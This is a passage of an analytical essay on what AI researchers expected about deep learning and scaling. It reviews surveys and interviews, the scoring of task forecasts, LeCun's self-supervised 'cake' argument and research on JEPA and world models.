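Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked how much faster AI would progress if all researchers had unlimited computational resources. A slight majority, 51.2%, thought the rate of progress would at least double. This may be the closest anyone came to asking about scaling before GPT-3. The responses show that many researchers thought a lack of computation was holding the field back. But someone who believed that size was the main thing missing should have expected far more than a doubling, so the 48.8% who expected less than a doubling probably did not think computation was most of what AI lacked. The majority may or may not have thought so, since faster computers also let people test new ideas more quickly.

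The same respondents saw OpenAI's chart of the rapid growth in the computation used to train leading systems, and they put the chance that the trend would last another ten years at more than 75%. Pesenti was more pessimistic, and thought in 2019 that nobody could keep up that pace.

### What experts said at greater length

Interviews have the opposite strengths to surveys. They record reasons, but from too few people to show how common a view was.

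The writer Martin Ford interviewed 23 prominent figures in AI for his book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018) and asked each for the year by which there would be at least a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence. Eighteen answered, and the average was 2099. With so few guesses, one or two very late ones can move the average by years. Ray Kurzweil said 2029 and the roboticist Rodney Brooks said 2200, while the others answered anonymously.

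Ford's interviewees were divided by background on how general intelligence would come about. Those who had made their careers in deep learning tended to think that progress would come from neural networks, while those from other parts of AI thought that other approaches, such as symbolic logic, would also be needed. Any claim about what most experts thought therefore depends on who counts as an expert. A poll at a machine learning conference reaches more people who work on neural networks every day than a poll of AI researchers in general, or of cognitive scientists, does.

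The most detailed record of the arguments comes from Carla Zoe Cremer, who interviewed 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020, just before GPT-3. Fifteen worked in machine learning or computer science. The rest were philosophers, mathematicians, cognitive psychologists, computational neuroscientists and an engineer. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes and covered what might keep deep learning from producing HLMI, which here meant a system that does as well as an average adult on tests of the mental abilities needed for economically relevant work.

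Cremer compiled 40 perceived limitations from these conversations. One was an insufficient ability to build and take apart sentences using grammatical rules. Another was difficulty with variable binding, which is attaching a role, such as "the person who gives", to whoever fills it in a particular case. The list also included a lack of conscious perception and vulnerability to adversarial attacks, in which someone makes a tiny change to an input that causes the network to misread it. Present-day language models routinely write grammatical sentences, which anyone can check, but there is no agreed test for conscious perception, and it is far from clear that a machine would need it to do people's work.

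Cremer asked the experts directly for limitations, with questions such as what deep learning would never be able to do, and the optimists named some too. Some of the forty limitations overlap, and others apply to AI in general. The total therefore does not measure how pessimistic the experts were. They all agreed that deep learning was useful.

Cremer also picked out five issues that optimists and pessimists both brought up in support of opposite conclusions.

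| Issue | What the experts disagreed about |
|---|---|
| Abstraction | Whether present networks form abstract concepts effectively |
| Generalisation | Whether networks' success on new test data is a reason for optimism |
| Explanatory models | Whether AI needs compact causal models of the world, and whether deep learning can build them |
| Emergence of planning | Whether networks will learn long-term planning if their training environment is complex enough |
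| Intervention | Whether AI has to learn by acting in a complex, real environment, and whether deep learning can support this |

A broader disagreement about scale lay behind these issues. Optimists were impressed by how much had already come from more data and computation, and thought new skills such as reasoning and planning might emerge as networks grew. They found it plausible that the field already had all the basic ideas it needed. Pessimists rarely believed that new skills would emerge this way. They expected each new feature of a problem to require disproportionately more data, and some compared faith in further progress to religion.

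Some of this disagreement was about how much computing power would be available rather than what was possible in principle. One optimist was sure that existing techniques would work "given evolutionary amounts of compute", or roughly as much as nature used to produce the human brain. A pessimist who called scaling infeasible could agree and still doubt that anyone would ever have such computers. The two would then disagree about future hardware and efficiency, which neither neuroscience nor philosophy could forecast.

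Cremer chose people for the variety of their arguments and did not count how many were on each side. The sides were not always clear, because most interviewees gave some credence to both. Still, the interviews show that some people outside OpenAI took scaling seriously before GPT-3, since several of these experts had already made the case for it.

### Surveys that asked directly

The view that most researchers before GPT-3 expected scaled deep learning to hit limits is an inference. It is based on the spread of answers in 2012 and 2013, the late dates for HLMI, the lists of limitations and the statements of well-known researchers, none of which is strong evidence. Better evidence comes from surveys after GPT-3, which asked researchers whether they thought scaling would be enough.

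For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022. They targeted people who had written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the previous three years, and 327 of them, about 5%, replied. Of these respondents, 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of established techniques would be enough to solve "any important real-world problem or application in NLP", given the data and computation that could exist this century.

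The survey took place two years after GPT-3, when the case for scaling was much stronger than in 2018. Support is unlikely to have been higher before then, so most language researchers in the late 2010s probably also doubted that scaling was sufficient. The statement was extreme, however. Someone who thought scaling would solve nearly every problem in the field but leave one important application unsolved would have had to disagree. The statement was also about language processing, not general intelligence.

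Other answers show that rejecting this statement did not mean rejecting deep learning. About half of respondents thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, and about half said the same of strong built-in assumptions designed by experts. Since 83% denied that scaling was enough, at least about a third of respondents must have done so without thinking that explicit linguistic structure was necessary. Although 72% said that the field was too focused on scale, 57% thought that recent work on large models was a significant step towards general AI. These figures are therefore good evidence that a majority expected scale alone to fall short, but much weaker evidence that a majority thought the missing piece lay outside deep learning.

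The sample was not representative of the field. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the membership of the main professional association, and many people had heard of the survey on Twitter. This could greatly affect the results on some questions. For example, 51% of all respondents agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, given enough data and computation, but the figure was 61% in the United States and 31% in Europe. Still, the bias would have to be very large for the 17% to become a majority in a representative sample.

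Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how others would answer. On average, respondents guessed that 47% would agree that scaling was enough, which was 30 points too high and the largest error in the survey. Researchers in 2022 heard a lot of talk about scaling and took it for a common opinion. Recollections of what the field used to think, such as Gwern's memory of a scornful consensus about GPT-3, deserve some caution for the same reason, though they may overstate how common skepticism was instead.

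A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, raised the question again for AI as a whole. AAAI (2025) received 475 responses, 67% from academia and 19% from corporate research. Of the respondents, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield artificial general intelligence. Fortune (2025) took this as support for LeCun, who had said that human-level AI would not come from just scaling up language models. The survey question was broader and covered all current AI approaches.

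The 76% may not be a share of all 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those for *AI Perception vs. Reality*, another chapter of the report, and 31% those on AI with a body. If general intelligence attracted a similar share, the figure comes from about 150 to 260 people who were interested enough in the subject to choose it. AAAI also does not give a response rate for its members.

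Among respondents who chose to answer the questions about reasoning, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the technique behind human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. That is a more specific and much stronger claim than doubting scale, and closer to what Marcus had argued in 2018. But these respondents had chosen a subject that symbolic AI had dominated for decades.

The meaning of "current approaches" changed between the 2010s and 2025, so similar survey answers don't show that opinion hardly moved. In 2018 the phrase would have suggested networks trained on labelled examples or on a single game. By 2025 it could include language models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning and that used outside software. AAAI mentioned such reasoning models among the research addressing the weaknesses of earlier language models, so one respondent could count them as a current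 approach and another as a departure from it. A researcher who doubted current approaches in both years might have been doubting two different things, and a method developed after 2018 might have answered the first doubt.

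## Forecasts for particular tasks

Forecasts for single tasks are easier to check than forecasts of general intelligence. In 2016, Grace and her colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers about when AI would manage 32 specific tasks. Several of these tested supposed limits of deep learning. Four of the task descriptions cite a 2015 critique of neural networks by the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and others. The Go description says that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 in his life.

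A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to. Each respondent saw four tasks, so between 24 and 52 people judged each one. As with high-level machine intelligence, some respondents gave the dates by which they thought a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and others gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

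The table covers twelve of the tasks. The "combined" forecast, from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, uses both kinds of answer. The "dates only" forecasts use only the people who were asked for dates, and give the median date by which they thought AI had a 50% chance of doing the task. AI Impacts published those forecasts for 2016, and the writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared them with the answers to a repeat survey in 2022. The last column follows Alexander's judgement as of June 2023, except for the two mathematics tasks, which AI managed later.

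| Task | Limit it tests | 2016, combined | 2016, dates only | 2022, dates only | Met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See one labelled image of a new object, then recognise it in real scenes as well as a typical person (training on other objects allowed) | Learning from little data | 2025 | 2024 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| Play a randomly selected computer game like a human novice after under ten minutes of play (training on other games allowed) | Transfer to new tasks | 2028 | 2026 | 2032 | Not by June 2023 |
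| Defeat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played | Learning from little data | 2034 | 2024 | 2032 | Not by June 2023 |
| Learn to sort lists of numbers much longer than any in training, without being given the form of the solution | Out-of-distribution generalisation | 2022 | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 (disputed) |
| Write concise, readable Python code for simple algorithms, given a specification and some examples | Handling symbols and rules | 2024 | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
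| Write a high-school history essay that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors | Open-ended use of knowledge | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Equal the best human entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | Multi-step reasoning | 2050 | 2051 | 2027 | By 2026 |
| Routinely and autonomously prove theorems publishable in top journals, and also think of the theorems | Abstract reasoning | 2059 | 2066 | 2037 | Proofs by 2026 |
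| Spend time in a virtual world, then write down the differential equations that govern it | Learning causal laws | 2031 | 2026 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee | Physical skill | 2022 | 2021 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its pieces and instructions with non-specialised robot hardware | Physical skill | 2024 | 2026 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
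| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets with a two-legged robot | Physical skill | 2028 | 2026 | 2032 | Not by June 2023 |

The two forecasts from 2016 can differ widely for the same task. For Go, people who gave dates expected a 50% chance within 8.5 years, but the median answer from those who gave probabilities was a 25% chance within 20 years. Because so few people answered for each task, a gap of a year or two between tasks means little.

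### Scoring the forecasts

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), Patrick Levermore of the research group Rethink Priorities scored all 32 forecasts as of February 2023. He judged that AI had done 10 of the tasks, while the experts had expected about 9. He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if AI had managed the task and 0 if it had not. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner, so they were about right on the overall pace.

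The experts were much worse at predicting which tasks would come first. A forecaster who knew only that about 9 of the 32 tasks would be done, and gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22, almost as well as the experts. Levermore's method was a little unfair to the experts because it rounded most of their probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%. Even so, their advantage was so small that judging one disputed task differently could remove it.

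Levermore scored the high-school essay task as not done because he could find no public report of an essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had received high marks. One teacher had given two of ChatGPT's history essays 9 out of 20 or lower. A commenter then had ChatGPT answer the survey's sample question, on how whaling affected the industrial revolution, and a history teacher gave the result 5 out of 9, a strong pass for a pupil of 14 to 16 but not a high grade. The task would have counted as done if the definition had required only a passing grade.

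The score also depended on the meaning of "feasible". Levermore counted only what laboratories had shown in public, although the survey had asked what they could do. He thought that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, met the definition for the essay task and probably already had its full abilities in February. The essay was therefore probably feasible by his cut-off date under the survey's wording, but he followed his own rule and did not change the score.

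Whether the experts beat a forecaster who gave every task 28% depends on whether AI is counted as able to write the essay by Levermore's cut-off date. The experts had given the essay a 10% chance after two years and 50% after seven, so Levermore treated their forecast for that date as 10%. Their squared error is (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if AI could not write the essay and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it could. Spread over 32 tasks, the difference of 0.8 raises the experts' score from 0.21 to 0.24. The other forecaster's score rises from 0.22 to 0.23, which is better than the experts' because lower scores are better.

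Alexander counted the essay as done in 2023, the year predicted in the dates-only forecast and three years earlier than predicted in the combined one.

Other definitions leave doubt about whether AI overcame the limit. Levermore and Alexander both counted the sorting task as done. One piece of evidence was a program that sorted up to a billion numbers over three times as fast as a standard method. But the task was meant to test whether a network could learn from short lists how to sort long ones, which a fast sorting program does not show. For the Python task, a language model can write the sorting algorithm quicksort from a specification, but its training data also contained many copies of quicksort. Whether it passes depends on whether "given only" a specification and examples covers only the prompt or also the training data.

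### How later surveys moved the dates

When Grace and her colleagues repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, they kept all 32 tasks, including some that AI had already managed. According to Alexander, AI had managed nine of the tasks by June 2023, and the new respondents had predicted later dates for all nine. They had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. They did not expect an AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, although a program called Pluribus had beaten a former champion in 2019.

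The odd results may have arisen because few people expect a survey to ask when something will happen that already has. That wouldn't explain the forecasts for five more of the tasks, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and could do all five, according to Alexander's judges.

Alexander concluded that the good results of 2016 were partly luck. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical forecast date moved back by three years. He suspected that many respondents had no worked-out view and chose a number of years that sounded right for a hard but not hopeless problem. If something happens in 2023, a forecast of "about seven years" would have been accurate in the 2016 survey but wrong in the 2022 one.

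Five of the dates moved earlier, however: those for the Putnam, publishable theorems, a bestselling novel, Python code and translating a newly discovered language. All five tasks involve text, code or mathematics. The date for the Putnam moved 24 years earlier, to 2027, and the date for theorems moved 29 years earlier, to 2037. Respondents evidently had some sense, even before ChatGPT was released, of where progress was fastest.

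A third survey followed in October 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, with about 250 estimates per task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that forecasts for 21 of the 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year. That is a small change given those releases, especially as the expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. The 2025 journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares forecasts for 18 of the tasks with those from the 2016 survey. Researchers expected 15 of them later than they had in 2016, and 3 earlier.

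### Whether the errors have a pattern

By June 2023, AI had managed six tasks four or five years ahead of the dates-only forecasts from 2016. It could transcribe speech, write simple Python code, answer both open-ended factual questions and questions with no settled answer, explain a program's moves in a game, and turn a short video into a view from a new angle. Five tasks were overdue: phone banking, playing the video games Starcraft 2 and Angry Birds, folding laundry, and beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. Levermore also found that text and code were ahead of the forecasts, while games and robotics were behind.

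This is weaker evidence than it looks. The experts had expected all six of the early tasks in 2026, so none of them could have been late in 2023. Of the overdue tasks, only one needs a robot, and only the Atari one limits how much a system may practise. The LEGO set, the race, the Go task and the unfamiliar game were not yet due in 2023 by most of the forecasts, so the fact that AI had not done them by then does not show the forecasts were wrong. Phone banking was late even though it is mostly a language task.

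Some tasks may also have been late because nobody tried them. Angry Birds was the only task for which the experts' 90% date had passed without success, but no major laboratory seems to have made a serious attempt at it. Developers may have neglected the Go task too, because once a program can beat every human player, they have little reason to build another that does so after training on only 50,000 games. Under the survey's definition, a task can be feasible before anyone has done it, so a scorer who waits for a public demonstration will wrongly mark some forecasts as too early.

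The error is much larger in mathematics, and harder to explain away. Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey added the task of solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, with no further human input. The forecast was that this would take 27 years, until about 2050. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than three years after the survey. Contest problems with known answers are far easier, so it is safe to say that AI had reached the standard of the Putnam task by 2026, at least 24 years before the combined forecast from 2016.

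The theorem task also requires the AI to come up with the theorems, but mathematicians posed the Navier–Stokes problem. A strict scorer could therefore count only the proving as done. Even then, AI did the hardest part of the task about three decades before 2059, the year forecast in 2016.

One half of the supposed pattern is well supported. AI did advanced mathematics much sooner than researchers expected, and writing and coding a few years sooner. The only evidence for the other half, that physical tasks and learning from little data came later than expected, is two overdue tasks in scorings that stop in 2023.

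### What the dates say about limits

Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave their latest dates for proving theorems, the Putnam competition and writing a bestselling novel, which are hard for nearly all people. They gave earlier dates for the tasks designed around deep learning's supposed barriers. The combined forecast was about 6 years for sorting long lists, 9 for recognising an object from one image, 12 for an unfamiliar game and 18 for Go. If respondents had thought those barriers were permanent, one might expect these tasks to have the latest dates. They may have judged difficulty by human standards instead.

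The typical respondent did not consider any of the tasks out of reach either. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance of success within 50 years was at least 40% for every task. It was 40% for theorems, 50% for the Putnam, 60% for Go and 90% for one-image recognition.

The survey was poorly suited to detecting a belief that a task was impossible. People who were asked for dates had to say when the chance of success would reach 90%, which assumes that it would. To combine the answers, Grace and her colleagues fitted each person's three numbers with a type of smooth curve that always climbs to 100% eventually. Someone who thought a task would never be achieved would therefore be counted as expecting it very late.

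The forecasts are good evidence that researchers expected AI's weaknesses in 2016 to be temporary. But like the dates for high-level machine intelligence, they cannot show whether those researchers thought scaling would be enough to overcome them, since most of the definitions specify what a system must do without specifying how.

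## Learning a model of the world by prediction

By the time of the 2016 survey, some of deep learning's pioneers already thought that AI would need to learn without labels to overcome its weaknesses. Most people then called this unsupervised learning. In their review for *Nature*, LeCun and colleagues expected it to become "far more important", because people and animals mostly learn how the world works by observing it rather than being told the name of every object.

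LeCun told *Spectrum* (2015) that unsupervised methods worked by then, but that one could get better results by collecting more data and training with labels. He expected this to change because the brain was so much better at learning without labels that he thought existing systems had to be missing some basic principles.

### The cake

LeCun made the full case in a keynote at the NIPS conference in December 2016. If intelligence is a cake, he said in the version that Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* quotes, the bulk of it is unsupervised learning, the icing is supervised learning and the cherry is reinforcement learning. The proportions came from a rough estimate of how much information a machine has to predict in each kind of training. LeCun (2017), in *A Path to AI*, a set of slides from the following month, gave these figures:

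| Part of the cake | Kind of learning | What the machine predicts | Information per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry | Reinforcement | An occasional reward | A few bits, for some examples |
| Icing | Supervised | A category or a few numbers | 10 to 10,000 bits |
| Sponge | Unsupervised | Any hidden part of the input, such as future video frames | Millions of bits |

The argument is that a network with more parameters needs more information to set them, so a machine that has to predict more can be larger. LeCun quoted a calculation by Hinton, who estimated that the brain has about 10¹⁴ connections and that a human life lasts about 10⁹ seconds. That is about 100,000 connections to set for every second of life, and Hinton thought that only the senses could supply that much information.

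Labels and rewards supply far less information than prediction does. A label that picks one of 1,000 categories gives about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), and a win or loss at the end of a game gives at most one. Yet people and animals learn about depth, gravity and the permanence of hidden objects with hardly any labels. LeCun concluded that a machine must learn as they do, by using what it has seen to predict what it has not. He expected such a machine to acquire common sense, which he defined as the ability to fill in blanks, and to plan by simulating the results of its actions before acting.

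Counting bits is the weakest step in the argument, because it shows that unlabelled data offer far more to predict, but not that a machine would learn anything useful by predicting it. The network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 had 60 million parameters and 1.2 million labelled pictures, so its labels held at most about 12 million bits, or a fifth of a bit per parameter. It still worked, though it needed special measures against memorising its examples. Most of the millions of bits in a video describe things like the flicker of leaves, and LeCun himself called them "unreliable bits" in his slides.

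In the abstract for his 2016 lecture *Deep Unsupervised Learning*, LeCun proposed training very large deep learning systems on unlabeled data. He expected training on labels to reach its limits, but he was not arguing against scale, and he expected the solution to come from within deep learning.

Hinton sounded more drastic. Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017) quotes him telling the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, and wanted to "throw it all away and start again". Others at the same event expected backpropagation to remain central to AI. Marcus, who welcomed the remark, attributed it to Hinton's worry about labelled data. But backpropagation does not need labels. It works with any differentiable error, including the error in predicting the next word, and OpenAI used it to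 train GPT-3 on unlabelled text. Hinton was right that the field had to depend less on labels, but it did so without the new algorithm he called for. In 2022 he proposed a replacement, the forward-forward algorithm, which has not displaced backpropagation.

Marcus did not expect learning without labels to fix the other faults on his list. Besides his doubts about data and inference, he thought that a system trained to predict video frames would still lack explicit variables, meaning slots that can hold any value, like *x* in an equation, and would be no easier to interpret or debug. He was more interested in how children, also without labels, set themselves problems, such as building a tower of bricks or climbing through the gap in the back of a chair. His claim about interpretation was well founded, since removing the labels does not make a network's parameters more readable. His doubts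 about inference were a guess about what large predictors would learn, which nobody had yet tested.

### Predicting words and predicting pixels

Prediction without labels worked for text years before it worked for video, mainly because models handle uncertainty differently in the two. A ball balanced on a ridge, for example, is equally likely to roll left or right.

A language model completing "The ball rolled to the" gives a probability to every word in a fixed vocabulary. If the next word is equally likely to be "left" or "right", the best prediction is 0.5 for each, and the loss is 0.69 whichever comes next. To continue the text, the model picks one of the two words at random, and either makes a sensible sentence.

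Suppose a network has to predict the next frame of a video in which a ball is equally likely to appear at either of two pixels. Each pixel is 1 if the ball is there and 0 if it is not. The network outputs one number for each pixel, and training reduces the squared error. If it always outputs (1, 0), predicting the ball on the left, its error is 0 half the time and 1² + 1² = 2 the other half, an average of 1. If it outputs (0.5, 0.5), its error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 every time. Training therefore favours two grey pixels, even though that frame never occurs, and the same averaging across thousands of pixels produces a blurred image.

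The network cannot list a probability for every possible picture, the way a language model does for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but even a ten-by-ten grid of black or white pixels can form 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, different pictures.

In 2016 LeCun hoped to solve this with adversarial training. One network generates a future and another learns to tell generated futures from real ones, so the generator has to produce a single plausible outcome. In his slides, LeCun called the method "extremely promising" but admitted that it was far from a complete solution.

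The error measure caused the blur, and better methods removed it. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), a model that generates images, video and three-dimensional scenes, can produce up to a minute of sharp video, and the company reports that it improves with more training computation. LeCun still objects to predicting pixels, though his objection has taken another form. He called it a false problem at a computer vision conference in September 2026, according to *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a report by the Chinese technology site 雷峰网. On this view, a machine that acts in the world needs to know where a ball will go, and predicting the exact shade of every blade of grass is wasted effort.

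### Predicting a representation

*World Models* (2018), an early experiment by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, had already run into this waste. They built a game-playing program in three parts. One network compressed each frame into a few dozen numbers, a second predicted the next set of numbers from the current set and the player's action, and a very small controller chose the actions. For a game based on *Doom*, in which the player dodges fireballs, they trained the controller entirely inside the second network's predictions. It then beat the score that counted as solving the task in the real game.

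The controller also learned to exploit errors in the simulation. When the predictions were nearly deterministic, it found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, and scored about 2,100 in the simulation but only about 190 in the real game. Making the predictions more random fixed most of the problem. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) classes the program among those that learned by reconstructing pixels. Ha and Schmidhuber noticed that its compression preserved the brick patterns on the walls in *Doom* but lost the road tiles that mattered in a racing game.

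LeCun's position paper of 2022, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed to stop reconstructing. In what he called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, an encoder turns the current picture into a list of numbers, its representation. A predictor takes this list and a possible action, and predicts the representation of the next picture. The encoder then processes the picture that actually follows, and training reduces the difference between the two lists. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) writes out the error for a recent version called LeWorldModel, here slightly simplified:

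error = ‖P(E(oₖ), aₖ) − E(oₖ₊₁)‖² + λR(E)

E is the encoder, P the predictor, oₖ the observation at step k, and aₖ the action. Because the model doesn't have to reconstruct the picture, the encoder can leave out the grass.

The encoder could also discard all information by turning every picture into the same list of zeros. The predictor could then always predict zeros and the first term would be zero, though the system would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. The term R(E) prevents it by penalising representations that are not spread out, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

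However, predicting representations does not eliminate averaging. Suppose the encoder records only the ball's position, as −1 for left and +1 for right. The prediction with the smallest squared error is 0, which puts the ball back on top of the ridge. The method can drop uncertainty about irrelevant details, but a predictor that gives a single answer still averages over outcomes that matter. LeCun's paper proposed adding a variable that selects one of the possible futures. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes a version that predicts probabilities, which its developers had tested only in theory and on toy problems.

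LeCun's group at Meta, Facebook's parent company, developed the idea in stages. *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models* (2026) traces the work from I-JEPA (2023), which predicted hidden parts of images, to V-JEPA (2024), which did the same for video. V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, was trained on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm to learn the effects of actions. Given a picture of a goal, the system predicts the results of different action sequences and picks the one expected to end closest to that goal. In laboratories absent from its training data, it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in most attempts. This is the best support so far for the cake as LeCun first described it, because nearly all the training consisted of watching video. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) notes the drawback that the system has to search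 through possible actions again at every step.

Comparisons from 2026 also favour predicting representations over predicting pixels for planning. *From Generation to Simulation* describes one study which found that video models learn features useful for action from prediction but not from reconstruction. Another study it describes traced successful planning to the combination of predicting representations and taking actions into account. According to the survey, a drawback is that people and ordinary software cannot read the predicted representations, whereas anyone can look at a generated video. None of these systems comes close to the scale of the leading language models, so the comparisons do not show which approach gains more from size.

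### Whether GPT-3 confirmed the forecast

GPT-3 learned by predicting hidden parts of unlabelled data, so one can read it as the success that LeCun had forecast. The abstract of his NIPS keynote, *Predictive Learning*, listed "images, videos and text" as the raw data that machines should learn from. His slides from January 2017 included missing words among the blanks that a machine with common sense should be able to fill. LeCun (2019) renamed the sponge in his cake analogy "self-supervised learning", the term that GPT-3's developers used for their own method the next year. Developers later built chatbots in the way the analogy describes, by training a large predictor on raw text, fine-tuning it on examples that people have written, and finishing with reinforcement learning.

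But text was a small part of what LeCun had in mind. His argument rested on animals, which learn without text, and his examples were mostly physical, such as falling blocks and objects hidden behind others. He wanted a machine that could predict the consequences of its own actions, whereas a language model in 2020 predicted what people would write. Text also provides little information by his own measure. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits, which is near the bottom of the range he gave for labels. A passage of 2,048 tokens, the most GPT-3 could take in at once, carries at most about 32,000 bits, compared with the millions he counted for video.

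LeCun, Bengio and Hinton also treated the matter as open when they published another joint paper, *Deep Learning for AI*, a year after GPT-3. The Next Web (2021) reported that their vision of the future still included machines that learn with little or no human help.

LeCun was therefore right that predicting unlabelled data would let networks grow far beyond what labels could support, as GPT-3 showed. He also expected the breakthrough to come from observing the world, but it came first from training on text. Reinforcement learning, the cherry on the cake in his analogy, accounts for much of the gain in reasoning since 2024. It supplies only a few bits per attempt, so the amount of information in a training signal is a poor guide to how much ability it adds. Reinforcement learning may add so much only because the model has already learned most of what it needs through prediction, which would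 be consistent with LeCun's analogy.

### Testing for world models

Whether text was enough depends partly on what a network learns by predicting sequences. It might build a world model, an internal model of the situation the sequence describes and how that situation changes. Or it might learn many shortcuts that usually give the right next word. Researchers have tested this mainly on small transformers, in worlds simple enough that they can check what the network has learned.

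Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). It never saw a board or the rules. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Li's team trained another small network to read the state of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity, and it was wrong for only 1.7% of squares. To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, they altered the activity to represent a different board. Its predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, which showed that it had learned a working model of the board by predicting moves.

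Keyon Vafa and colleagues set a harder test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models nearly always produced legal turns and valid routes. But two routes that end at the same junction should allow the same continuations, and the models often treated them differently. The street map that Vafa's team reconstructed from the models' answers contained streets that do not exist. When the team forced a detour at 1% of turns, the share of valid routes fell from nearly all to about two-thirds for models trained on efficient routes. Models trained on random wandering did much better. For Othello, too, random games gave a more coherent model than tournament games, so varied data seem to matter as much as the training method.

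In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues tested whether a model that learns to predict well also learns the underlying law. Their transformer learned to predict the orbits of planets accurately. They then fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets and looked for a formula that fitted its predictions. Instead of Newton's law of gravity, they found a formula that made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

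These results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Othello-GPT shows that a network can keep track of a state when the next move depends on it. The taxi and planet models show that accurate prediction on familiar cases does not guarantee a model that is coherent in other cases. But these were small networks trained on a single kind of data, so the results provide little evidence about how well present-day language models have learned a model of the world.

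Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any agent which reliably achieves a wide enough range of goals with many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from its choices (*General agents contain world models*, 2025). For example, to estimate how likely a sticky door is to open at each push, one can offer the agent a choice between two goals, that the door opens at most 30 times in 100 pushes or that it opens more than 30 times. A competent agent chooses the likelier goal. Repeating this with other numbers shows where its choice switches, which roughly gives the probability implied by its behaviour. The more steps the agent can handle and the less often it fails, the more accurate the extracted model must be. Agents that pursue only immediate goals need no such model.

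The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can see, so it does not apply directly to a chatbot or a robot. Where it does apply, it holds however the agent was trained. A language model that could reliably carry out long and varied tasks in such an environment would have a model of that environment, even if it had learned only from predicting text and from rewards. This counts against the view that language models cannot have world models at all, but it does not show that they have a good model of the physical world, which LeCun denies.

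### LeCun's position and AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he still considers language models useful and good at handling sequences of symbols, but thinks they will not lead to real intelligence, partly because a small child has taken in more of the world than a chatbot gets from all its text. AMI is building models meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does.

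The company has so far shown research but no products. Begeek's *World models* (2026) describes it as one of several well-funded firms in the field that say little about what they will sell. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, said it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

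In October, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) published *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. They proved that, under idealised conditions, joint-embedding networks trained separately on text and on images learn the same representation of the world, up to a rotation, if each training pair consists of two observations of one scene, such as two captions of the same photograph. They also showed that next-word prediction is a weaker method of the same kind. It pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation, and because these share the author's wording as well as the subject, the network uses part of its capacity to represent the wording.

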